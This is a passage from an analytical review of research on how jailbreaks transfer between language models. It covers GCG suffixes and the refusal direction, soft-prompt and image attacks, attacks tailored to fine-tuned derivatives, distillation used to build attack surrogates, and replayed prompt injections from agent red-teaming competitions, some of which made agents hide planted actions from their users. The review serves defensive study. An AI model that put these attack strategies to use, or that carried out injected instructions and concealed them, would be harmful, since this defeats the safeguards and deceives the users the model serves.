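The relation was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which the researchers take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70B Llamas. The six models form 15 pairs, four of which join models from the same family. This is weak evidence for a claim about scale, and the study includes no model released after 2024.

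The correlation also doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations. In the version of the plot that Angell showed, pairs from different families had lower similarity than those from the same family. Members of a family share a developer, much of their training data and probably a recipe for teaching refusals, so the safety-training explanation also predicts that they would fail together. The best evidence against attributing the correlation to shared safety training is an experiment in which training one model on another's harmless answers raised both their similarity and the transfer between them.

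Another objection from a listener at the talk was that a Llama model would represent harmless text almost identically before and after refusal training, even though it declines harmful requests only afterwards. Angell replied that similarity on harmless prompts is a weaker kind of similarity than similarity on jailbreaks, so finding a correlation with it is the stronger result. He accepted that the listener could construct a counterexample.

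The objection seems right, but the correlation probably survives it because the study's statistic depends only on how the source model ranks prompts. Two models can rank jailbreaks similarly even if a thousand of them work on one model and only ten work on the other. Similar representations may explain the shared ranking, while safety training may determine how many of the prompts work. Both explanations would then be partly right, and developers could reduce the number of transferable prompts without changing the ranking.

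### Role-play against ciphers

If jailbreaks exploit a common encoding of language, those written in ordinary language should transfer best. Persona prompts are written this way, and they ask the model to play a character or invoke some authority or good purpose. In the 2026 version of the study, they transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise a request by manipulating its characters. Angell and colleagues infer that persona prompts act on what models have in common and that ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

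The comparison between personas and ciphers is qualitative, and other causes could produce the same pattern. A cipher can get past the refusal and still yield nothing because the model misreads the request, which Angell described as a common way for such attacks to fail. For example, a reader who asks the library's assistant for the murderer's name in a message with no vowels may get a polite answer about something else. A cipher attack may also fail on a small model because it can't decode text that a larger one reads easily. Persona prompts are also among the strongest attacks on any one model, and the same study found that strength on the source model predicts transfer too. Part of the gap in transfer between personas and ciphers could therefore be a difference in strength.

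Persona prompts can also work unevenly across models. Angell described one well-known example that worked extremely well on between three and six of the 20 models and weakly on the rest. On Qwen 2.5 7B, its average strength across the 313 requests was close to 0.9, and it also broke the Gemma 2 models, but Llama 3.1 8B refused it. Qwen and Gemma come from different companies, so the prompt did transfer between model families, but an attacker who had tested it on Qwen would have been wrong to expect a score of 0.9 on any model of similar size.

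### The push away from refusal

Ball and colleagues approached the question from inside the models and asked what a working suffix changes there. Their starting point is the refusal direction, an idea they take from Arditi and colleagues. Average a model's representations of many harmful requests, average its representations of many harmless ones, and subtract:

v = mean(a_harmful) − mean(a_harmless),

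where each a is the representation of a prompt's final token at one chosen layer. Subtracting v from the model's internal numbers while it reads a harmful request makes refusal less likely, and adding v makes the model refuse harmless requests.

The direction gives every prompt a score, a · v, which says how strongly the prompt triggers the model's internal sense that it should refuse. The push of a suffix is the drop in that score when the attacker attaches it:

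push = a_request · v − a_request+suffix · v.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers and v is (1, 0). A request sits at (5, 1), and the suffix moves it to (2, 3). The push is 5 − 2 = 3. The suffix also moves the second number by 2, which has nothing to do with refusal. Ball and colleagues call this second change the orthogonal shift.

They used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model, on four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3.2 1B. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model, and fitted a statistical model to predict success. The figures below are their coefficients converted into odds. The right-hand column covers another possible predictor, the similarity between the language model's representations of the request a suffix was made for and the request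 it was tried on.

| Model | Factor by which the odds of success grow with a typical (one standard deviation) increase in push | The same for similarity between the two requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13 | 1.9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 18 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 35 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.6 | 1.3 |

Multiplying the odds by 13 raises a 1% chance to about 12%. Similarity between requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model, so a suffix made for a question about poisons has little advantage on other questions about poisons. Together, the push, the orthogonal shift and the request's own refusal score explained between 50% and 69% of the variation on three of the models, but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

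The result is slightly less informative than it looks. The refusal direction, measured just before the reply begins, is close to being the model's decision to refuse, so finding that successful suffixes lower it is close to finding that they stop the model refusing. The finding still rules out other routes. For instance, a suffix could have worked by confusing the model about the topic, which would have shown up mainly as orthogonal shift.

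Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on a single model. Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between one pair of models, in both directions. When suffixes made on Llama 3.2 were tried on Qwen, a larger push again correlated with more success. When suffixes made on Qwen were tried on Llama 3.2, too few succeeded for the analysis to find a relationship. One possible explanation is that Llama 3.2, the stricter model, requires a larger push, so a suffix that works on it has more than enough push to work on Qwen. A single pair of models can't establish this.

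The researchers then changed GCG to also reward the push, which raised the share of request and suffix combinations that broke Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting. Rewarding the orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, but in a much smaller test where the difference was 24 successes. Rewording requests to lower their refusal score helped only slightly. So the refusal direction explains a lot about which suffixes work, but knowing it doesn't help an attacker much.

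A model's internal representations can also help predict which jailbreaks will transfer to closely related models. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read these representations, to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to a model fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B Chat. The probes read only the base model's representations, and their training included no data from that fine-tuned model. Their accuracy was about 75% or higher from around the fifteenth layer upwards. How good that is depends on the share of jailbreaks that transferred. If three in four failed to transfer, a probe that always predicted failure would also be right 75% of the time.

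GCG suffixes are only one family of attack, and others may work differently. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) compared several. For each type of jailbreak, it averaged the difference between a model's representations of requests with and without the jailbreak. These differences fell into groups by kind of prompt, such as personas, fictional settings and changes of style, which suggests that each family acts on the model in its own way. But steering the model with the difference from one group made jailbreaks from another group succeed less often, by more than chance would explain.

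Both observations can be true if working jailbreaks share one effect, such as weakening the refusal signal, and each attack family also has effects of its own. An attack that relies mainly on the shared effect would be more likely to transfer. However, the evidence comes from the internals of individual models, and two attack families could exploit the same weak point in one model even if another model lacks it.

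### Changing the words and changing the numbers

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an attack transfers depends on where the attacker intervenes. They predict that attacks on the input, such as jailbreaks written in words, can transfer because every model receives the same words. They expect that attacks that directly change a model's internal numbers usually won't transfer, because each model has its own.

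They prove this for a simple case. Model A turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and computes its output by weighting the numbers in it:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

Model B has the same representation transformed by an invertible matrix Q, with weights adjusted to match, so that it holds Q⁻¹φ(x) and uses the weights Qᵀw. The Q and the Q⁻¹ cancel, and B's output equals A's for every input. Now change the input by δ. Both models produce f(x + δ), so an attack on the input does identical damage to both. If the attacker instead adds d to the internal numbers, the outputs are

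model A: f(x) + w · d

model B: f(x) + w · Qd.

These agree only if w · Qd = w · d, and an arbitrary Q won't satisfy that.

Suppose the library's assistant represents each question with two numbers, how forbidden it looks and how long it is, and decides whether to refuse based on the first. The question about the murderer is (2, 3). The bookshop's assistant stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, (3, 2), and decides based on the second. If an attacker with access to the library model's internals subtracts 2 from the first number, the assistant answers. The same subtraction in the bookshop's model gives (1, 2), which changes only the length, so that assistant still refuses. Rewording the question to look innocent lowers the forbidden number in both models, so both answer.

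An internal attack is extremely unlikely to transfer when the representation has thousands of numbers. If Q is a random rotation, the expected damage to model B is zero, and the attack is as likely to strengthen the refusal as to weaken it. The effect on B is typically about √(2/(πH)) times the size of the damage to A, where H is the length of the representation. For H = 4,096, that is just over 1%, and the chance of reaching a tenth of the damage to A is below three in a billion.

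The half of the proof about inputs is close to a tautology, since two models that give the same output for every input will fail on the same inputs. Real models don't compute the same function; Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, for example, respond differently to the same suffix. The theorem can't establish how different two models may be before a jailbreak stops transferring. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. The half about internal attacks is more informative, because it shows that such attacks can fail to transfer even between models that behave identically.

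The neighbour measure of Angell and colleagues ignores rotation, because rotating a model's representations leaves the distances between prompts unchanged. Models A and B would score a perfect 1 if Q were a rotation. The measure is therefore sensible for jailbreaks written in words, but poor for attacks on a model's internal numbers.

The experiments mostly support the prediction. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Patterns added to the picture fooled the other classifiers about as often as the one they were made for, or slightly less often. Patterns added at an internal layer mostly failed on the others, though those added at the first layer sometimes worked. Optimising a pattern on up to seven classifiers at once made no apparent difference to transfer.

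For language models, the internal attack was a soft prompt, a block of 80 learned lists of numbers that the attacker feeds into the model in place of words and that matches no text anyone could type. Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts on eight models and tested each one on other models with representations of the same length. Soft prompts that worked on the model they were optimised on mostly did not increase harmful answers on the others. They did transfer between fine-tuned versions of a single Llama model, whose internal numbers were almost the same.

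This experiment is weaker than the one on images. The soft prompts varied a lot in how well they worked even on their own model, and the researchers say this limits their conclusions. For the comparison with text, they cited the 2023 GCG results instead of running suffixes on the same groups of models. GCG suffixes often fail to transfer between safety-trained models too, so they might also have failed between some of these pairs.

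Another result does favour the geometric explanation. Gupta and colleagues compared the numbers that models use to represent text, using one similarity measure that depends on their order and orientation and one that doesn't. Some pairs of unrelated models scored as high as 0.99 on the second measure but below 0.05 on the first. Two models can therefore organise text in nearly the same way and still store it too differently for a soft prompt to work on both.

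An attacker can't send a soft prompt to a closed model, because a chat window accepts only text and files. In many chat windows, those files can include images, which the model converts into numbers rather than words.

### Image jailbreaks

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Many combine an encoder that analyses the image, a projector that converts the encoder's output into numbers the language model can use, and the language model itself. Schaeffer et al. and Rando et al. reported in 2024 that images optimised to jailbreak one vision-language model did not work on others. In one attempt, even an image optimised on eight models at once showed almost no transfer.

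Gupta and colleagues explain this with the same distinction. Each developer trains its own projector, so a pattern of noise that steers one language model reaches another as a quite different set of numbers. They argue that an image affects a language model less like a sentence and more like direct tampering with its internals. They found that immediately after the projector, no two of the models they compared had similar representations of the same photographs. When they skipped the image encoder and projector and optimised the numbers that enter the language model, the attack did transfer.

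Text attacks transferred between some of these vision-language models, where image attacks had failed. The researchers took 16 models from one research collection, optimised a GCG suffix on two of them without any images, and tested it on the other 14, with three random starts. Even a single suffix could have a 100% attack success rate on some targets and zero on others. The rate tended to be higher on targets built around the same language model as one of the two used for optimisation. An attacker therefore couldn't count on a suffix transferring to any particular target.

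The revised version of *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* suggests that mismatched projectors act as a natural defence against transfer. Another paper at the same conference, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on that. It presents UltraBreak, a method for producing images that work on many harmful requests and on models other than the one they were made for. The paper reports that UltraBreak consistently outperforms earlier image jailbreaks.

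The UltraBreak paper argues that earlier images overfitted to their source model because the search could use any noise and aimed for an exact wording of the reply. UltraBreak restricts the search to patterns that survive changes to the image, and it rewards replies for having the right meaning, whatever their wording. The results on over-optimised GCG suffixes are consistent with this explanation.

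UltraBreak contradicts the strong claim that image attacks can't transfer unless someone aligns the models first, but it doesn't contradict the proof. In the proof, the attack that transfers is a change to the input, and an image is an input because every model receives the same pixels. Gupta and colleagues classed image attacks as attacks on a model's internal representations because of how projectors handled fine noise in the models they examined. But a projector has to handle a photograph of a cat well enough for the language model to recognise a cat, however much its internal representations differ from another model's. Projectors may handle a sturdy pattern more like the cat than like the noise, and then it would transfer for the same reason that wording does.

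## Shared training data, base models and distillation

Two models can process text similarly because one was built from the other, they share a component, or one was trained on the other's answers. In experiments, each of these links increased the transfer of attack prompts, though by very different amounts.

### From a base model to its derivatives

Few organisations train a language model from scratch, because it costs too much. Suppose a library wants an assistant that knows its catalogue. It downloads an open-weight chat model, trains it for an hour on several thousand example questions and puts this fine-tuned derivative online. Readers can only chat with the derivative, but anyone can download the original, whose parameters are almost the same. An attacker could develop a jailbreak on the original and then paste it into the library's chat window.

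*One Leak Away* measured how often attack prompts made on an open model also work on models fine-tuned from it. The researchers took eight open chat models released in 2023 or 2024, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one separately on five public datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. The training was light, a single pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples, and the derivatives still refused almost every harmful request sent without an attack. The researchers then used GCG to make suffixes for 100 harmful requests on each original model and tried them on its five derivatives.

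The paper calls the original models "pretrained", but their developers had already trained all eight to refuse harmful requests. The derivatives therefore inherited the original models' refusals as well as their knowledge of language.

The study's measure counts a request only if the attack succeeds on both models, and divides by all the requests tested:

share succeeding on both = ASR on the original × transfer rate.

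A low figure can therefore mean that the attack rarely worked on the original. Dividing the figure by the attack success rate (ASR) on the original, which the researchers list separately, gives the transfer rate in the strict sense. All figures in the table are percentages, and those for derivatives are averages over the five.

| Original model | Suffix works on the original | Works on both original and derivative | Transfer rate (calculated) | Suffix made on the derivative itself | Suffix made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B |
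|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45 | 24.4 | 54 | 47.4 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24 | 9.4 | 39 | 29.6 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34 | 12.4 | 36 | 34.8 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43 | 17.2 | 40 | 43.8 | 19.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 48 | 17.8 | 37 | 48.4 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54 | 30.0 | 56 | 59.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 64 | 24.4 | 38 | 65.0 | 9.8 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 72 | 39.6 | 55 | 70.2 | 21.8 |

More than half of the working suffixes stopped working after brief fine-tuning that had nothing to do with safety. GCG run directly on the fine-tuned models broke them about as often as it broke the originals, so the models had not become harder to attack. The lost suffixes probably depended on details of the original's parameters that a little training was enough to change, which would be the same overfitting that seems to limit transfer between unrelated models.

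Still, an attacker does better with the derivative's own base model than with an unrelated one. The last column gives the results for suffixes optimised jointly on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. Excluding derivatives of Llama 2 7B, these suffixes succeeded on 9% of requests on average, against 21.5% for suffixes made on the derivative's own base model. The joint suffixes did slightly better only for DeepSeek. In a wider comparison, the researchers made suffixes on seven of the originals and tried each set on the derivatives of all seven. In every case, the suffixes that worked best were those made on the derivative's own original.

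In the two Llama 2 rows, suffixes from the 7B model and Vicuna broke derivatives of the 7B model on 40.2% of requests, but derivatives of the 13B model on only 0.6%. The 7B and 13B models come from the same developer and had much the same training, but Meade and colleagues had already found that suffixes do not transfer from one to the other. Inheriting a model's parameters seems to matter far more for transfer than having the same developer and similar training.

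The joint suffixes also beat the suffixes made on Llama 2 7B alone, which succeeded on 24.4% of requests to its derivatives. The Vicuna version in this test is a fine-tuned Llama 2. Optimising on two related models at once may have kept the search from relying on details specific to one of them, making the suffix more likely to work on a third. This is one comparison on one base model, and it was not designed to test that idea.

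Similarly, images crafted to jailbreak a base vision-language model often fail on its fine-tuned versions unless the search accounts for fine-tuning. One method, Simulated Ensemble Attack, adds random noise to the image encoder during the search to imitate changes that fine-tuning might make. *One Leak Away* adapted this technique to text by adding noise to the language model's last layer while GCG ran. Averaged over the eight base models, the noisy version succeeded on 25% of requests, against 22% for ordinary GCG, a gain too small to conclude that the technique works for text.

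Another image technique concentrates the attack on the layers that fine-tuning changes least. It succeeded on 2% to 11% of requests, far fewer than ordinary GCG. The researchers could not clearly identify any such layers when they compared Llama 2 7B with its five derivatives, which may explain the low success rate.

### Attacks that anticipate fine-tuning

The researchers then built an attack, Probe-Guided Projection, whose search favours prompts likely to still work after fine-tuning. It learns what such prompts have in common from other derivatives of the same base model. To attack the derivative trained on mathematics, for example, it used the four trained on general instructions and programming, and never queried the target itself. On average, it succeeded on 63% to 89% of requests, depending on the base model.

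The gain comes both from breaking the original model more often and from producing prompts that survive fine-tuning more often, and the study's measure combines the two. On Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 45% of requests and 54% of those successes survived fine-tuning, which gives 24% of all requests. The new attack succeeded on 87% of requests and about 80% of those successes survived, which gives 70%. Most of the improvement on Llama 2 therefore comes from breaking the original model more often. On Llama 3 8B, the new attack succeeded on 96% of requests and 79% of those successes survived. On DeepSeek 7B, all its prompts worked and 89% survived.

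The attack worked even when it had few other derivatives to learn from. Against one Llama 2 derivative, it succeeded on 59% of requests after learning from a single other derivative and on 67% after learning from three. Whether those derivatives had been trained for a task similar to the target's made little difference. Against a model fine-tuned on programming, the attack succeeded slightly more often without another programming model among its examples (76%) than with one (72%).

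Further changes to a derivative reduced the attack's success only moderately. Training on human preferences after fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 points. Running a derivative at lower numerical precision, or adding a watermark to its output, changed the rate by six points at most. On derivatives of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the attack succeeded on 52% to 64% of requests. But the researchers had fine-tuned both with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition. They acknowledge that LoRA changes a model's representations less than full fine-tuning does, so the result may not hold for large models that a company retrains more thoroughly.

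The results on the smaller models need the same caution, because the researchers made all the derivatives themselves with the same settings, so the attack was developed on models made the same way as its target. They did vary the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the number of passes on one Llama 2 derivative, and the attack's success stayed stable. The main experiments do not show how often an attack would still work if a company trained for longer on private data, deliberately changed how the model refuses requests or put filters around it.

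A shared base model also mattered less for this stronger attack. For many pairs of models, prompts developed on a base model other than the target's own still succeeded on more than 60% of requests. Prompts developed on Qwen 7B worked better on a DeepSeek derivative than on Qwen's own. Prompts developed on Llama 2 13B transferred poorly, averaging about 37% on derivatives of other models. A matching base model was usually best, but often only modestly better than a good unrelated one.

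These cross-model rates are surprisingly high. Other groups found that suffixes almost never transferred to Llama 2 and other strictly trained models, but here prompts from unrelated models seem to break them regularly. This attack's prompts read more like ordinary language than GCG's, which could explain some of the gap. However, the result comes from one team, and replicating it independently on the same models would be more useful than testing more variants.

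### Does fine-tuning preserve the weakness or the parameters?

The same paper proposes a defence in which the company secretly rearranges the downloaded model before fine-tuning it as usual. The company shuffles the order of some internal units and multiplies some parameters by random factors, then makes matching changes elsewhere so that the model gives exactly the same answers as the original.

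The defence cut the new attack's success rate from 70% to 18% on derivatives of Llama 2 7B, from 76% to 28% for Llama 3 8B, from 89% to 31% for DeepSeek 7B and from 67% to 23% for Gemma 7B. An attacker who guessed a random rearrangement and trained a derivative from it reached about 30% with the best of ten guesses, and each guess took about 12 hours of graphics-processor time.

In the paper's formulas, the shuffle and the scaling cancel inside each layer, so every layer's output stays the same and the derivative keeps the representations that the attack targets. The researchers say the rearrangement works because the derivative no longer has those representations, which is hard to accept as it stands. Gupta and colleagues also proved that a change to the input does identical damage to two models that compute the same function, so the rearranged model must be just as vulnerable as the original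 until somebody fine-tunes it.

The protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning. Shuffling alone should make no difference, since training would make the same adjustments to the same units in a different order. Scaling could matter, because a training step of a given size has a different effect on a parameter that has been multiplied by ten. The rearranged model may then end up with quite different representations from an ordinary derivative, even though both learned the task equally well. If so, a derivative inherits a weakness only to the extent that fine-tuning keeps its representations close to the original model's. This explanation is a guess, and it fits poorly with the finding that ordinary changes to the learning rate made no difference. A simple test would be to measure how far the representations of protected and unprotected derivatives move from the original's.

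### Finding out which base model a product uses

An attacker who wants to exploit a shared base model must know which model it is. Some companies disclose this, and *One Leak Away* cites Replit and Phind, two makers of programming tools that have publicly named the open models their products are built on. The paper also cites tests that identify a derivative's base model from its answers with more than 90% accuracy. These tests require querying the target, but the queries can be harmless.

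An attacker may not need the base model. When the researchers ran their attack on one Llama 2 derivative, the resulting prompts transferred moderately but consistently to the others. If the library and the bookshop had fine-tuned the same open model, a jailbreak found on a leaked copy of the bookshop's assistant would have some chance of working on the library's.

None of this gives an attacker a direct route to the largest commercial assistants, because outsiders have no base model to download when a company trains its own model and never publishes the parameters. The results on derivatives matter for the many smaller products built on open models. *SALSA* and the other suffix papers provide little evidence about those products because they test mostly OpenAI's models.

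### Common components

Two vision-language models can share a language model but process images differently, or share a vision component but use different language models, so researchers can test which shared part helps an attack transfer. In their test of text suffixes on 16 such models, Gupta and colleagues found some sign that a shared language model helped, but little or no sign that a shared vision component did.

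The result for the vision component was almost inevitable. The researchers sent only text, to isolate transfer through words, so the component had no image to process. The component could have affected the result only if training alongside a particular image encoder had altered the language model. The test therefore can't show whether a shared vision component would help an image attack.

The finding on language models is more useful, but it largely repeats the comparison between base models and derivatives. Two models built around the same language model start from the same parameters, so they also share a design, a tokenizer, training text and early refusal training. The evidence is also weaker than in the study of derivatives, because the researchers inferred the pattern from scatter plots of widely varying results.

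### Design and data

It would help to know which of these inherited features matters, because developers could reduce transfer by building models differently if it depends on design. If it depends on training text, changing the design would achieve little, since companies that train on the public web will use overlapping text whatever they build.

Existing comparisons cannot separate the effect of shared training data from the effect of shared model design. Even in the study of 380 model pairs, models from the same family had much of both in common. Outsiders also can't measure how much training text the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models share, because the companies do not publish their full training sets. Some of the similarity between families could come from overlapping text, and some from all three companies using much the same kind of network.

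Results on images suggest that attacks can transfer between models without identical parameters. Patterns added to pictures transferred almost fully between the ten classifiers of Gupta and colleagues, which differed only in their random starting values. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples that could work even between networks trained on different images. For text, results from the two Llama 2 models suggest the opposite, although the search for attack prompts was responsible for part of the failure to transfer.

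A cleaner experiment would train several language models from scratch, some with the same design on different text and others with different designs on the same text. Researchers would then develop attack prompts against each model and try them on the others. This would be extremely expensive with models of commercial size. Small models would be affordable, but they may not behave like large ones. Meade and colleagues suspected this problem in their test with 1.3-billion-parameter models.

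### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation makes models more alike without giving them shared parameters. A developer collects answers to many questions from one model, called the teacher, and trains a second model, called the student, to imitate them. Vicuna, a well-known example, was trained on conversations between people and ChatGPT.

The results of Zou and colleagues only weakly support their suspicion that learning from ChatGPT's answers helped Vicuna's suffixes work on GPT-3.5. The better of the two suffixes made on Vicuna alone worked almost as well on PaLM 2, a Google model whose answers Vicuna had not learned from, as on GPT-3.5. Learning from ChatGPT may have helped, but differences in how strictly the companies trained their models could produce the same pattern.

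Angell and colleagues tested the idea directly by distilling one model into another and comparing transfer before and after. They used three pairs of models from different families, with the teacher as the target of the attack and the student as the source.

| Teacher (target) | Student (source) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B |

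The researchers collected each teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained the student on them for one pass. Fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals, so they mixed in 5,120 refusals that the student itself had written in response to harmful requests. They never sent the teacher a harmful request, to imitate an attacker who doesn't want to attract attention from the company that runs the target model.

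The student's representations of text soon became more like the teacher's. For the Gemma and Qwen pair, similarity on the neighbour measure rose from 0.28 to 0.42. With 100 neighbours for each prompt, this means about 59 shared neighbours, up from about 44. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes for one pass of training, since similarity between the 20 models in the main study was rarely above 0.5.

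To measure transfer, they took the prompts that were strong on the student and averaged how well those prompts did on the teacher:

transfer score = average of δ(p̃, teacher) over all prompts p̃ with μ(p̃, student) ≥ τ,

where μ is the mean judge score over ten answers, δ is the highest of the ten, and τ is a threshold that they varied from 0.5 to 0.9. This is close to a transfer rate, except that it averages scores instead of counting successes.

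The transfer score rose for all three pairs at every threshold, especially at the higher ones. The researchers then ran GCG on each student before and after distillation. Suffixes from the distilled student always transferred better to the teacher, and the gain was greater for larger students.

In the first of these tests, distillation changed which prompts counted as strong on the student, making the student a better filter for picking out prompts that would work on the teacher. This is useful to an attacker who wants to send only a few prompts. Each prompt worked exactly as well on the teacher as before, because the prompts came from a fixed collection and the teacher never changed.

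Distillation can make a student better at filtering for prompts that work on its teacher without teaching it anything specific about that teacher. Suppose five prompts are strong on the student before distillation and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on the teacher. The transfer score, which is their average, is 0.4. If training on refusals makes the student stricter in general, so that the last two prompts no longer pass the threshold, the transfer score rises to 0.63. The same selection could have raised the score for an unrelated target.

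Testing the distilled student's strong prompts on a third model would settle this. If transfer to the teacher rose much more than transfer to the third model, the student had learned something specific to the teacher. Training a student only on its own answers and refusals would also help, because any gain could then not come from the teacher. The GCG test is less exposed to the problem because the researchers made new suffixes on each version of the student. But it uses the same thresholds, so a stricter student could again leave only the strongest suffixes.

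As a control, the researchers distilled one model into another of the same family, such as an 8B Llama 3 into a 3B one, and similarity hardly changed. They suggest that distillation can only align two models so far, and that models in a family already resemble each other because they have the same training data or because the smaller one was distilled from the larger. This is a control on similarity, and the claim that similarity causes transfer would be better supported if transfer also hardly changed in those pairs.

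The timing of the changes also raises some doubt about that claim. Similarity jumped early in training and levelled off well before the end, but the transfer scores did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. That is plausible, but it would also mean the neighbour measure misses part of what distillation changed.

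Even so, this is the best experimental evidence that transfer does not depend only on common gaps in refusal training. The students learned nothing about how their teachers refuse, yet the attack still transferred better. The evidence comes from three pairs of models, and the teachers were all open models from 2024 with no filters in front of them.

If the result holds for closed models, an open model trained on a closed model's answers would be a surrogate for it, even if the open model's developer did not intend that. An attacker could also train a surrogate deliberately. The 52,000 questions in the experiment were ordinary requests for help, so a company screening for forbidden requests would find nothing to block, though it might notice the volume. Fewer questions might be enough, since similarity levelled off early, but transfer did not follow similarity closely enough to estimate how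 many.

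## Attack strategies in ordinary language across models

In the study by Angell and colleagues, persona prompts transferred far more often than ciphers. An attacker who writes in ordinary sentences may therefore depend less on a surrogate that resembles the target. But a plain-language prompt can transfer to another model in more than one way.

Suppose a reader has talked the library's assistant into naming the murderer in a book. He can paste the same message into the bookshop's assistant. He can reuse it as a template, changing only the book's title and the shop's name. Or he can write a new message, using the skill he gained the first time. Researchers have measured the transfer of exact texts, templates and skill, and the transfer rate for one is a poor predictor of the rates for the others.

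### Replaying exact texts

Most of the evidence on whether the exact text of an attack transfers between models comes from two public competitions hosted by Gray Swan AI, an AI security testing company, with support from government institutes and AI developers. Participants attacked AI agents in simulated settings for prize money, and the organisers then replayed successful attacks on other models.

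*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier competition, which ran for a month in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, a medical clerk's assistant must not reveal other patients' records. Some participants attacked by chatting with the agent, and others used prompt injection. Participants succeeded more than 62,000 times, about once in 29 attempts, and every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario.

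The organisers then kept up to five strong attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in all, and tried them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten, most models did so in nearly all of them. Most of the 19 had been used in the competition, so the collection included attacks written for them. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had not, so every successful attack on them had transferred from another model. The organisers report that the attacks worked well on both.

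Attacks transferred especially well between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which fits the findings on shared lineage. In a recorded talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

The later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), dealt only with prompt injection. Most attacks counted as successful only if the agent carried out the hidden instruction and, as a new condition, didn't mention it in its final answer. The novelist's web page would have to make a visiting agent reserve her book and then report back to its user without mentioning the reservation. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. The ASR, here successes divided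 by attempts, ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models resisted best, but participants saw the models under random names, which limits the scope for favouritism.

To test transfer, the organisers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They ran these 2,679 attacks once each on all 13 models and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without extended reasoning. (Models that can't process images received 2,449.) The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. These figures somewhat overstate transfer because they include attacks that people originally wrote for the target. About 67 attacks worked on Opus. The collection contains 44 that had already beaten Opus, and at least half of those worked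 again, so at most about 45 of the 67 came from other models, a transfer rate of no more than about 1.7%.

Many attacks also failed when the organisers replayed them on the model they had originally beaten. On the Claude and GPT models, replayed attacks succeeded 50% of the time or slightly more. If an attack works only half the time on its source model, a 50% transfer rate may mean that it works just as well on the target. Dziemian and colleagues could run each attack only once per model, and they acknowledge that several runs would give more stable results.

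Neither competition found that more capable models reliably resist transferred attacks. In 2025, the organisers compared each model's average transfer ASR with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found only a weak tendency for higher-scoring models to be safer. The small models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness. In 2026, the correlation between GPQA score and competition ASR was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models (p = 0.3). Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored around 85% on GPQA, but their ASRs were 4.8% and 8.5%. An attacker therefore can't use a model's benchmark scores to predict how many transferred attacks will work on it.

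A third set of human-written attacks transferred much less. *CounterSteer* (2026), a defence paper, replayed entries from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge to hijack an email assistant, on models the participants had not targeted. Without the new defence, only 7% worked on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The scenario contained two warnings against following instructions in emails, and removing both raised the rate to 25%. The researchers describe such attacks as model-specific.

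The type of attack probably explains much of the difference. Most of the LLMail-Inject entries used encodings and other disguises meant to evade a detector, and these worked about 0.4% of the time, similar to the result for ciphers. Attacks that forged the format of the conversation, so that the planted text looked like a message from the user or a command by the agent itself, worked 10% to 30% of the time and accounted for at least 90% of the successes on both gpt-oss and an unrelated Qwen model. Forged messages and commands were also among the strategies that transferred best in the 2026 competition, at about 30%.

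### Templates with small changes

The organisers of both competitions looked for templates by searching for successful attacks with nearly the same wording. A small language model turned each attack into a list of numbers, giving similar texts similar lists. They compared two lists a and b by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. In 2025, they looked at each attack's 100 nearest neighbours and linked it to those that targeted a different scenario and had a similarity above 0.9. In 2026, they linked attacks with a similarity above 0.8 and kept groups that covered at least three scenarios. A cluster is a set of attacks that such links connect, directly or through other attacks.

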